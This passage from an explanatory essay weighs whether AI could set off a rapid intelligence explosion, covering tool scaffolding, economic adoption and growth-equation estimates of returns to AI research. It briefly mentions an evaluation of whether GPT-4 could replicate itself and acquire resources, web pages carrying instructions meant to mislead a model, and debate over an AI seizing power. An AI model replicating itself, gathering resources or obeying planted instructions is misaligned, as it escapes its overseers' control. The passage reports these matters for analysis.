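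Drexler regarded fixed versions as good engineering. They still allow AI to improve AI, but they make each round slower. If it takes three months to train and test a successor, ten rounds take two and a half years, even if the AI has all its ideas on the first day. An AI could rewrite the software around it in hours, and developers can make smaller changes to a model without training it from scratch. FOOM could happen in days only if those quicker changes were enough to reach superintelligence, or if the AI found a much faster way to learn.

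## Why doubters of FOOM expected much from GPT-4 with tools and web access

A model whose weights stay fixed can still become more useful, because developers can improve the software around it. This is one reason many people who doubted FOOM in 2023 still expected a great deal from GPT-4. How much existing AI changes the world is a separate question from how fast AI improves itself, just as electric motors transformed factories without designing better motors.

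Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that most economists who study AI's impact leave out recursive self-improvement, while most work on explosive growth ignores the practical constraints of running an AI laboratory.

In March 2023 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, told his readers to calm down about GPT-4 but predicted that much would come from systems like it. John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, held a similar view in *An AI Miracle Malcontent* (2023), as did Owen Cotton-Barratt in *On the future of language models* (2023). In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology*, and so did Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The economist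 Daron Acemoglu expected much less, estimating in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years.

| | Large effects on the world | Small effects on the world |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a sudden explosion | Yudkowsky | Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow version, but do not predict it |
| Doubts or does not assume one | Hanson, Christiano, Brooks, Langford, Cotton-Barratt, Narayanan and Kapoor, Erdil and Barnett | Acemoglu |

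The people in the table's bottom left cell still disagree about how fast change will come. Hanson expects far faster growth than Narayanan and Kapoor, who think change will take decades. Christiano doubts a fast takeoff but doesn't rule it out.

### How a text predictor uses a search engine

Suppose someone asked GPT-4 in 2023 how many yen they could get that day for 2,750 euros. The text OpenAI trained the model on mostly ended in September 2021, so it did not include that day's exchange rate. The model was also unreliable at long multiplication. With tools, it could get around both problems while still only predicting text.

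The developer first adds a description of each tool to the text that the model receives. One tool might take a search query and another a calculation. Given the question and these descriptions, the model writes a request in the format that the developer specified, with the name of the search tool and a query about the exchange rate. An ordinary program recognises the format, pauses the model, runs the search and adds the result to the text. If the rate is 158.4 yen to the euro, the model then writes a second request, to multiply 158.4 by 2,750. The program returns 435,600, which the model includes in its answer.

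None of this changes the weights. The exchange rate is only in the model's context, the text it is working from, so the model has to look it up again in the next conversation unless the software saves it. The standard version of GPT-4 could work from about 6,000 words at a time, so on a long job the software also had to choose what to keep in the context.

The model can use the same kind of request to take actions, such as sending emails or booking flights, if the program supports them. It can also check some of its own work. The program can run code the model has written and return any error message, and the model can then try again.

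Developers can also improve a system by calling the same model several times in a better order. In 2023, one developer built a tool that searched a company's documents to help its support staff. At first he found perhaps 40% of the results useful. He then kept the same model but had it write three questions that the documents might answer, look up each one and summarise the answers. He roughly estimated that 80% to 90% of the results were useful after this change.

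Tools also have limits. A calculator doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the problem and enters the wrong sum. A web page may be mistaken, or may contain instructions meant to mislead the model. Brooks thought that linking GPT to a robot would work badly because the model couldn't connect its words to the real world. That objection is fair for a model that has only seen text, but search results and error messages give a model some information about the world, and later models can also use images.

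### What AutoGPT could not do

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, nine days after releasing GPT-4. Plugins let the chatbot use other companies' services, such as Expedia for travel and Wolfram for mathematics. OpenAI itself supplied a web browser and a tool for running code. It switched off browsing in July because the feature sometimes reproduced paywalled text, restored it in September, and dropped plugins the following spring in favour of other ways to connect tools.

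AutoGPT seemed closer to the AI of the FOOM debate. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it as free software on 30 March 2023. A user gave it a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next step, carried it out and added the result to the context. It could search the web, save files, run code and continue without waiting for human input.

In practice, GPT-4 with tools and web access rarely finished anything substantial. It repeated steps, lost track of its goal as the context filled up, and built on its own mistakes, and it did not improve with experience.

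Long jobs were so hard because errors compound. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the system never corrects an error, a job of 20 steps succeeds about 36% of the time and one of 50 steps only about 8%. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the 50-step job succeeds about 61% of the time. A small improvement in the model can therefore make a useless program useful, which fits Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, but it doesn't follow that the program could then improve itself without limit.

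Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, test whether an early version could replicate itself and acquire resources on its own. The testers let it run code and pass work to copies of itself, but found it ineffective at both replicating and acquiring resources. So GPT-4 with tools was a long way from FOOM in 2023, and people who expected large effects from it had reasons other than FOOM.

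### How many tasks software could speed up

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much difference the added software could make. The second "GPTs" stands for general-purpose technologies, such as printing or the steam engine, which spread widely and lead to many further inventions. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

They used O*NET, a database that divides 1,016 American occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. A task counted as directly exposed if the model could do this through a simple interface such as ChatGPT. Tasks that would also require additional software that somebody could build went into a separate category. The human raters were the authors and people experienced in reviewing the models' answers for OpenAI. GPT-4 also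 rated the tasks.

| Share of tasks exposed | Human ratings | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15% | 14% |
| Model, plus half of the tasks that need added software | 31% | 35% |
| Model with added software | 47% | 56% |

The difference is larger still if we count workers with many exposed tasks. On the human ratings, only 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone. Up to 49% had at least half their tasks exposed when other kinds of generative AI and added software were included. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives similar figures for jobs, about 1.8% without added software and just over 46% with it.

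The 15% figure is less solid than its closeness to 14% suggests, because the human and GPT-4 ratings often disagreed about which tasks were exposed. They agreed on about 81% of tasks, but two raters who each picked about 15% of tasks at random would agree on about 75%. Relative to chance, the raters agreed much more about what GPT-4 could eventually do with added software. They agreed on 82% of tasks in that case, when chance would give about 50%.

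Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and exposure can't be used to predict it. The larger figure includes tasks for which nobody had yet built the software. The raters knew language models well but did not know most of the occupations, and the method gave barbers a surprisingly high score. Both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings, and tasks where rules or custom require human judgement. We should also expect adoption to be slow for these tasks.

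Time saved on a task can also be a small part of the time spent on a job. If all of a worker's tasks take equally long and AI halves the time for the half that are exposed to it, the worker saves a quarter of the working day. The employer gains only if the worker can use that time for something valuable.

Acemoglu estimated a productivity gain of only about 0.66% over ten years, although he took about 20% of tasks as exposed, using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of the exposed tasks in that time, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that doing so would cut the cost of each by about 14%. He multiplied the 4.6% by the 14% to get the gain. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, also started from task exposure, but in 2023 they estimated that generative AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American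 labour productivity growth for ten years after widespread adoption. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but most of the gap comes from assumptions about adoption and savings that can't be derived from the exposure figures.

Eloundou and colleagues had a stronger argument for large effects than these percentages. They expected the economic effect of language models to keep growing even if developers stopped adding capabilities, because firms would still be building products around the existing ones. They also suggested a modest feedback loop, in which models good enough at programming help people build tools that make the models more useful. By the definitions given earlier, that is a form of recursive self-improvement in the deployed system, but it doesn't require each round to be faster than the last.

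### Reasons for doubt, and for high hopes

Brooks had seen decades of excitement about AI, from the search programs of the 1960s to AlphaGo. He thought people had overestimated nearly all of these advances at first, yet almost every one had lasting effects in forms nobody had predicted. He expected the same of GPT, mainly where a person checks the results. For example, he described how Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked an early version which software libraries he might use for a programming project. The answer only had to be roughly right, because Brockman could work out the rest himself.

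Brooks also gave an example of what can go wrong. He asked ChatGPT how to move part of an old program to Apple's newer M1 chip. It perfectly explained how to do it on the older chip, which he had been doing for ten years. Someone who knew less might have believed the answer.

His technical reasons for doubt have held up less well. He wrote that GPT models cannot reason, which is hard to defend now that language models solve unfamiliar puzzles and find new algorithms. He allowed that original work might come from "some other sort of engine attached to them", and FunSearch, with its separate evaluator, is close to that description. But his case for large effects did not depend on the models getting much better, because people can benefit from an unreliable adviser if they catch its mistakes.

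Langford was more impressed by GPT-4, which changed his view of language models from "really good autocomplete" to something with considerable reasoning ability. He thought AI would still need substantial changes to its underlying methods to master memory, gathering information and making good decisions. He doubted that a superintelligence would suddenly take over the world, partly because even it might be unable to break codes. He also pointed out that large organisations already have abilities beyond any one person's, and that societies know something about how to restrain them.

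The point about codes is a weak reason for confidence, because attackers often get into computer systems without breaking any code, through software errors or by tricking somebody into giving them a password. Langford's argument is also about whether an AI could seize power, not how fast it could improve. Though he doubted a takeover, he was still worried about the future. He could imagine "a desolation of jobs in a decade or two", when AI can do almost every present-day job and most people can't learn new skills fast enough to earn a living.

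Cotton-Barratt compared language models to a large, cheap workforce of experts who are all slightly drunk and working from home. Anyone who could catch their mistakes could get a lot of useful work from them. He expected the first important uses to be in expert advice, management and perhaps software development. He thought that together these might change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that much of the necessary technology already existed.

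He expected automating research and automating the ability to form and carry out plans to be harder and more important than these uses. People want more legal advice when it gets cheaper, but at some point they have enough. Society's demand for research is much less limited, and research can also lead to better AI. He therefore expected several years of transformative growth before anything stranger happened, partly because he thought progress from training on human text would slow near human level.

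### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, though they are often taken for AI sceptics. They think we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, but they don't claim its effects will be mild or predictable. They mainly argue that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, and that a better model changes society only after a long chain of events.

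Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides the chain into four stages and says that Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to unfold on a "timescale of decades". Someone invents a method, such as a new way to train models, and a company turns it into a product. People and firms then start to use the product, and finally organisations, laws and customs change to make full use of it. In Narayanan's example of the first three stages, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals then start to make simple apps with it.

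Each stage has its own limits on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically only after a change to the product, when GPT-5 began switching to these models automatically. The last stage can be the slowest. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

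They conclude from this that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. An AI could improve its own design, but most of what limits the building and deployment of powerful AI lies outside that design. For example, a better algorithm doesn't get a hospital to reorganise its wards. They add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how fast people and organisations change what they do, and not test scores, can show whether their view is right.

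Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The disagreement is partly about where the important events happen. In *AI 2027*, automated AI research leads to superintelligence inside a laboratory within a few years, before most of the world has adapted to AI.

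The argument about adoption is much stronger for the wider economy than for an AI laboratory. A company that builds an AI to do its own research doesn't need to persuade a customer, wait for a regulator or redesign somebody else's organisation. It already has the computers and the people who understand the product. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the laboratory still needs chips, electricity and experience of how its systems work in the real world. The disagreement would then be about what limits research rather than how fast society adopts AI, and slow hospitals and old radar systems are little evidence about those limits.

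### Automating ordinary work first

Erdil and Barnett expect much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they don't think automated research will be its main cause. They dispute the view, common among the heads of AI companies, that AI will matter most by speeding up research and development (R&D). Their post appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter in which authors give their own views.

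These doubters start from the sources of past growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of this came from capital, in the form of more and better equipment for workers. By their estimate, private and public R&D each contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year, together roughly a fifth of the total. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so there would be far more to gain from using a machine that could do all kinds of work outside research than within it.

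Growth could still be fast. If AI can replace labour broadly, the larger economy can reinvest its output in more machines and more AI. Erdil and Barnett think this "general automation explosion" could make growth at least ten times as fast as today. They expect most people to notice it well before science speeds up, because waves of automation will already have displaced many workers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them said that he expects AI eventually to match or exceed people in virtually every domain, even though he doubts FOOM.

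Their second argument is that research is harder to automate than it looks. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, using equipment, directing studies and coordinating with other people. An AI able to do all of that could also do many jobs that are more routine, so they expect those jobs to be automated first. They also think an explosion driven only by better software is unlikely, mainly because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas.

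Medical scientists are a poor example for the question of FOOM, because AI researchers don't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples. They work mostly on computers, at companies that know the work well and can record every step. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* gives further reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers are very well paid, so an AI that is expensive to run would be worth using there first. Few rules require a human to do the work. In research, the best idea also matters more than the bad ones, whereas in surgery a single error can be fatal.

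AI companies may also concentrate on their own research and leave other work for later. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a year or two in which publicly available models are much worse at other tasks than they could be, because the most talented developers work on skills that help AI research. Automation would then arrive more abruptly for a teacher or novelist than for an AI researcher. In that case, Erdil and Barnett would be wrong about the order of events, even if ordinary work provided most of the economic value.

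Their figures on economic growth are also weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than against the company heads' claims. R&D's share of past growth reflects research done by people, so it doesn't show how fast AI would improve if machines did the research. Something can also be decisive without providing most of the economy's value, since a lead in chips or weapons could give a country or company great power while chips or weapons were still a small part of output.

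### Tools as a cheap way to raise ability

People who expect FOOM can agree that tools made GPT-4 more useful and take this as support for their own view. If a few weeks of programming can make a fixed model much more capable, an AI that programs well could do the same for itself without waiting for a new training run. Any ability that developers had not yet unlocked would then be a reserve the AI could use quickly, like the spare computing power in Yudkowsky's argument.

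Tom Davidson, whose model of a gradual takeoff was discussed earlier, and three colleagues estimated the size of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They looked at tools, better prompts, and scaffolding (software that breaks a job into steps and feeds them to the model), as well as methods for generating better training data and choosing the best of several answers. Some of these require further training, but far less than building a new model.

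Davidson and his colleagues compared the gains by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model with a search tool does as well on a test as a model that has no tool but was trained with ten times the computing power, the search tool is worth a tenfold increase. Most of the methods they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase on the relevant test, and some more than twentyfold. The further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

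These gains are large relative to their cost. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so a fivefold gain equaled about 14 months of that growth and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. But the estimates came from comparing published results, not from new experiments. Each also applies to particular tests, since a tool such as a calculator helps a great deal with arithmetic but not with translation.

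The gains don't necessarily multiply either. Two fivefold gains make a 25-fold gain only if the second helps as much after the first as it would have alone. If both fix the same weakness, the second may add almost nothing. Developers also build successful methods into later models, which leaves less for new scaffolding to improve. For example, they trained models to reason step by step instead of relying on prompts to get them to do so.

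For scaffolding to cause an explosion, each improvement would have to help the AI find still better scaffolding. In 2023, Cotton-Barratt guessed that the returns would not be high enough, but he admitted that this was a guess about a very important number. There is also little reason to expect the gains to stay in one project. Anyone with access to a model can build tools for it, as thousands of people did with GPT-4, so improvements that need few resources can speed up the whole field without putting one developer far ahead.

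Cotton-Barratt thought a slower route was more likely to work. A model that gives better answers when it has more time to think could write better training material for its successor, which would then think better still. He guessed that each round might cost between $100 million and $100 billion. He thought that once the process was working well, it might produce centuries' worth of progress in thinking in a year.

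## Would automated research outrun diminishing returns?

Cotton-Barratt's guess about centuries' worth of progress in a year can only be right if better AI speeds up research more than the shrinking supply of easy discoveries slows it down. Economists have a standard equation for comparing these two effects, and since 2024 several groups have tried to estimate its values for AI.

### Jones's growth equation

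The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how technology grows across a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

*dA/dt* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when AI can reach the same capability with half the computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, *dA/dt* is how fast efficiency improves, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

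The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.9, the rate rises 1.87 times, and if it is 0.6, only 1.52 times, because some researchers try the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same team can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If β is 0.6, the team's yearly percentage gain falls by about a third each time efficiency doubles.

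When β is above zero, people can keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage rate only by adding researchers. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is the returns to research effort, *r*. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2.

If research is fully automated and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Each doubling then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. The percentage growth rate of *A* is therefore proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It rises as AI improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the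 rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, the rate keeps falling.

Ord points out that, because *A* measures efficiency, this is a model of a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but they become no more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Ord also uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the total power to which *A* is raised once AI does the research. Both versions of *r* equal 1 when λ equals β. Above that point, λ/β shows only that progress accelerates, while the rate of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β.

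The table shows two cases with the same *r*, both assuming that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. The figures are illustrative, not estimates from any of the papers.

| | λ = 0.9, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* (λ/β) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ord's exponent (1 + λ − β) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Rise in pace with each doubling of efficiency | 23% | 15% |
| Efficiency gain by the time the pace is ten times as fast | About 2,150-fold | 100,000-fold |
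| Time until the pace is ten times as fast | 2.7 years | 4.1 years |

In both cases, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite within six months after the pace reaches ten times its starting value. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, but the result shows how much of the acceleration comes at the very end.

### What past research shows about *r*

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that sustaining the regular doubling of chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This result shows only that β is above zero, though people often cite it as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which suggests an *r* of about 5. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes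 equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. Still, research productivity can fall sharply in a field where *r* is well above 1.

The evidence for AI itself is thinner. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that training efficiency in computer vision had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew heavily on such work in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI did all the research. A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, without more or better chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that the same studies do not find that progress in AI algorithms accelerates when the amount of research labour stays fixed. Any acceleration therefore has to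 come from growth in the number of AIs doing research.

Later authors most often use the estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, November 2025). To measure research effort, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They compared the growth in papers with earlier estimates of how fast efficiency had improved in each field. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

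The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, so even its low end is just above the threshold. For the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so either an explosion or a fizzle is possible. For example, if *r* were 0.7 and λ were 1, progress would slow to less than a quarter of its initial speed after five doublings of efficiency.

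Counting papers also misses many of the people who contribute to progress. Modern language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision, but the researchers who developed it don't appear in the count for language models. The count also largely misses the many people who train models at companies and publish little. For their measure of efficiency, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate per field, so they had to assume steady progress.

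Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language models roughly threefold. With computing power weighted at two-thirds and staff at one-third, *r* is about 0.96. This method has the opposite gap, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also drew on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic inputs grew more slowly, so including them would raise *r*. Two reasonable methods for the same field therefore give estimates on opposite sides of 1. They conclude that, given the existing data, experiments would now teach us more than further modelling.

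### How large the explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask how much progress would happen before it ran out. They start with the figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
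| Tools, prompts and later training add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer brings new methods within reach | 1.7 |
| Earlier research uses up some of the best improvements | 1.2 |

Some of these steps have evidence behind them, such as the fall from 3 to 1.7. It comes from an OpenAI study that held performance fixed and found efficiency doubling every 16 months, compared with nine months in Epoch AI's estimate. Others are closer to guesses, such as the first adjustment, which doubles *r* because small machine learning experiments suggest multiplying it by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Without that adjustment, the final estimate would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2, too low to sustain an explosion. Because of this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden allow *r* to be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, and give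 it about a 60% chance of starting above 1. Their *r* already includes a penalty for fixed computing power, so we can't directly compare it with the estimates based on counting papers.

Their model also includes a sudden jump in the pace of software progress at the start. They imagine an AI system good enough to replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their median guess is that software progress would then be eight times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, though they allow for anything from two to 32 times as fast. They base this mostly on expert opinion, including a survey of five researchers, combined with a simple economic model.

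They assume that software efficiency can improve by at most six to 16 factors of ten after full automation, a range based partly on how efficiently people learn. As efficiency approaches the limit, *r* falls in a straight line to zero. They ran the model many times, varying the uncertain quantities, and got the following probabilities.

| Total progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
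| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A year's worth of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at the recent rate, from both better software and more computing power. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so six years' worth of software progress counts as three years' worth of overall progress. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

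In their central case, the feedback loop adds little to the pace. If every quantity takes its median value, *r* starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 after about seven doublings of efficiency. By then, according to their formula, the pace is only about a sixth faster than just after the initial jump. Progress is fast mainly because the company suddenly has far more researchers, who also think much faster. The acceleration is still large, but it's closer to a single big step than to Good's chain of ever larger improvements.

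### A year's progress in five weeks

The most prominent recent version of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Chan, Winter and colleagues published in September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. They argue that AI companies may automate most, and possibly all, of their research within a few years. If *r* then stays at the levels that Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else gets in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

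The supplement to the paper shows how they get these figures. They average the results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. The difference between the two exponents is 0.39, which makes each doubling of efficiency take about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with a recent estimate for training efficiency. The second takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

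The first year and a half of this explosion would bring nine doublings, which would take about 40 months at today's pace. The most dramatic part would come afterwards. The calculation starts from the point when AI does all the research, which it does not yet do, and it leaves out any shortage of computing power or data. A rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback in 2026 is still too weak to sustain an acceleration.

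The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace with no initial jump. Chan and colleagues separately estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

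If a jump of that size made progress eight times as fast from the start, the same equation gives a further tenfold rise in about two months instead of 17. The starting pace therefore matters at least as much as *r*, and the historical estimates of *r* don't measure it.

### The exponents behind the forecast

The value of λ, 1.40, is a weakness in this calculation. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, so they help one another more than they duplicate work. The standard model assumes the opposite. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values "unrealistic" and say the data are too poor to estimate the two exponents separately. They hope the ratio between the exponents is still about right. But Chan and colleagues' timetable depends on the difference between them, so a reliable ratio would not be enough.

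The table uses the same equation and first doubling time of 4.5 months to show how long the pace would take to rise tenfold for other values of λ. These are again simple calculations, not published forecasts.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.4 | 27 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| λ = 1 | 37 months | 23 months | 14 months |
| λ = 0.6 | 60 months | 36 months | 23 months |

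Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 as their central value for λ, though they say they know of no good evidence about it. With that value and an *r* of 1.4, the tenfold rise takes three years. Within Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, it takes from less than a year to five years, leaving out values of *r* below 1, with which it would never happen.

Holding *r* constant matters even more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but they don't include this in their timetable. Suppose we start with their exponents but let *r* fall in a straight line, as Davidson and Houlden do. If efficiency has room to grow by 11 factors of ten, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, the pace peaks at between four and five times its starting value. Even with 16 factors of ten, the top of their range, it peaks at just over nine times. A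 straight line is only a guess, and *r* might stay high for longer and then drop quickly. But the tenfold acceleration requires returns not to fall while efficiency rises several hundredfold, and nobody has shown that they wouldn't.

Past measurements of *r* may also be misleading because computing power was growing quickly at the same time. Some improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains only when developers train models with a great deal of computing power. Anyone who estimates *r* from paper counts credits these gains to the researchers, so *r* could be lower when the supply of chips stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and stops growing, all their estimates would fall by two-thirds, to below 1.

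The true value of *r* could also be higher than the estimates suggest. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training and ignore later training and tools, which have brought large gains. They also treat making AI more capable as equivalent to running more copies of it. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, an increase in an AI's capability would add more to research than an equivalent increase in the number of copies.

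### Whether human research is a good guide

All these estimates use research by people to predict research by AI. Jones's equation fits economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues say that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, but that an automated workforce might grow that much in months or years at the current rate of efficiency gains. No historical record shows what happens when research effort rises that fast.

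Taken literally, the equation gives absurd answers for very large increases in the number of researchers. If 20 million AI researchers replaced 2,000 people, progress would immediately become about 400,000 times as fast if λ were 1.4, and about 250 times as fast if λ were 0.6. Ho and Whitfill use the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models at OpenAI. Infinitely many copies of him could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for the results of experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Phil Trammell, an economist, has proposed an equation in which the current state of the software limits how much extra researchers can add at once. Ho and Whitfill think this deals with the problem but makes the returns harder to estimate.

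Automated researchers could also duplicate each other's work more or less than people do. Copies of one model might tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ. But they could also share results immediately and take on whichever task was most useful, while people take months to hire and train. We don't know which effect would be larger, and we can't find out from the record of human teams.

The other uncertain step is the link between *A* and *L*. An AI that needs half as much computing power to run can do the work of twice as many researchers, so in that case *L* is proportional to *A*. But the available estimates of *r* measure how efficiently developers train AI, not how efficiently they run it. More efficient training mostly gives a company a better model, not more copies of the old one. To use those estimates, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the value of a better model rises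 in proportion to the efficiency of its training, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

These objections leave the case for acceleration plausible but far from established. The central estimates of *r* for AI are mostly above 1, and falling research productivity does not refute them. But most of the evidence comes from paper counts in three fields, and changing how we measure research effort or account for computing power is enough to move *r* below 1. A forecast that includes both outcomes, like Davidson and Houlden's, therefore represents the evidence better than a single date for a tenfold acceleration.

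### The speeds compared with FOOM

Even in the optimistic calculations, progress is much slower than FOOM for most of its course. Davidson and Houlden call their forecast more conservative than that of Bostrom, who thought AI could plausibly rise to superintelligence within days or weeks. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast. They do not expect it to be 30 times as fast unless a major new approach replaces current methods.

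We can use their figures to see what FOOM would require. They cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of what six years of progress at recent rates might achieve. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million AIs thinking 120 times as fast. Each would be about three times as far above a top expert as a top expert is above an average one. Most people would call that far superhuman. Progress would have to be 72 times as fast as it is now to get there in a month, and more than 300 times as fast to get there in a week.

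Jones's equation does reach such speeds if *r* stays constant. With Chan and colleagues' values, efficiency becomes infinite after about 19 months, and the pace passes 100 times today's about six days before that. The equation is least reliable in these last days, because by then efficiency has risen more than 100,000-fold and each round of research, including training the next model, would have to take almost no time. This is a reason not to read the result as a forecast of FOOM after a year and a half of warning.

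Yudkowsky could reply that these estimates are based on gradual improvements made by people, whereas he expects an AI to redesign the way it thinks. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their model leaves out any new kind of progress that superhuman AI might discover, as well as the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation. FOOM therefore remains possible, but the measured returns to research don't support it, so the argument for it has to rest on the redesign Yudkowsky expects.

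## Could computing power, data or time hold the loop back?

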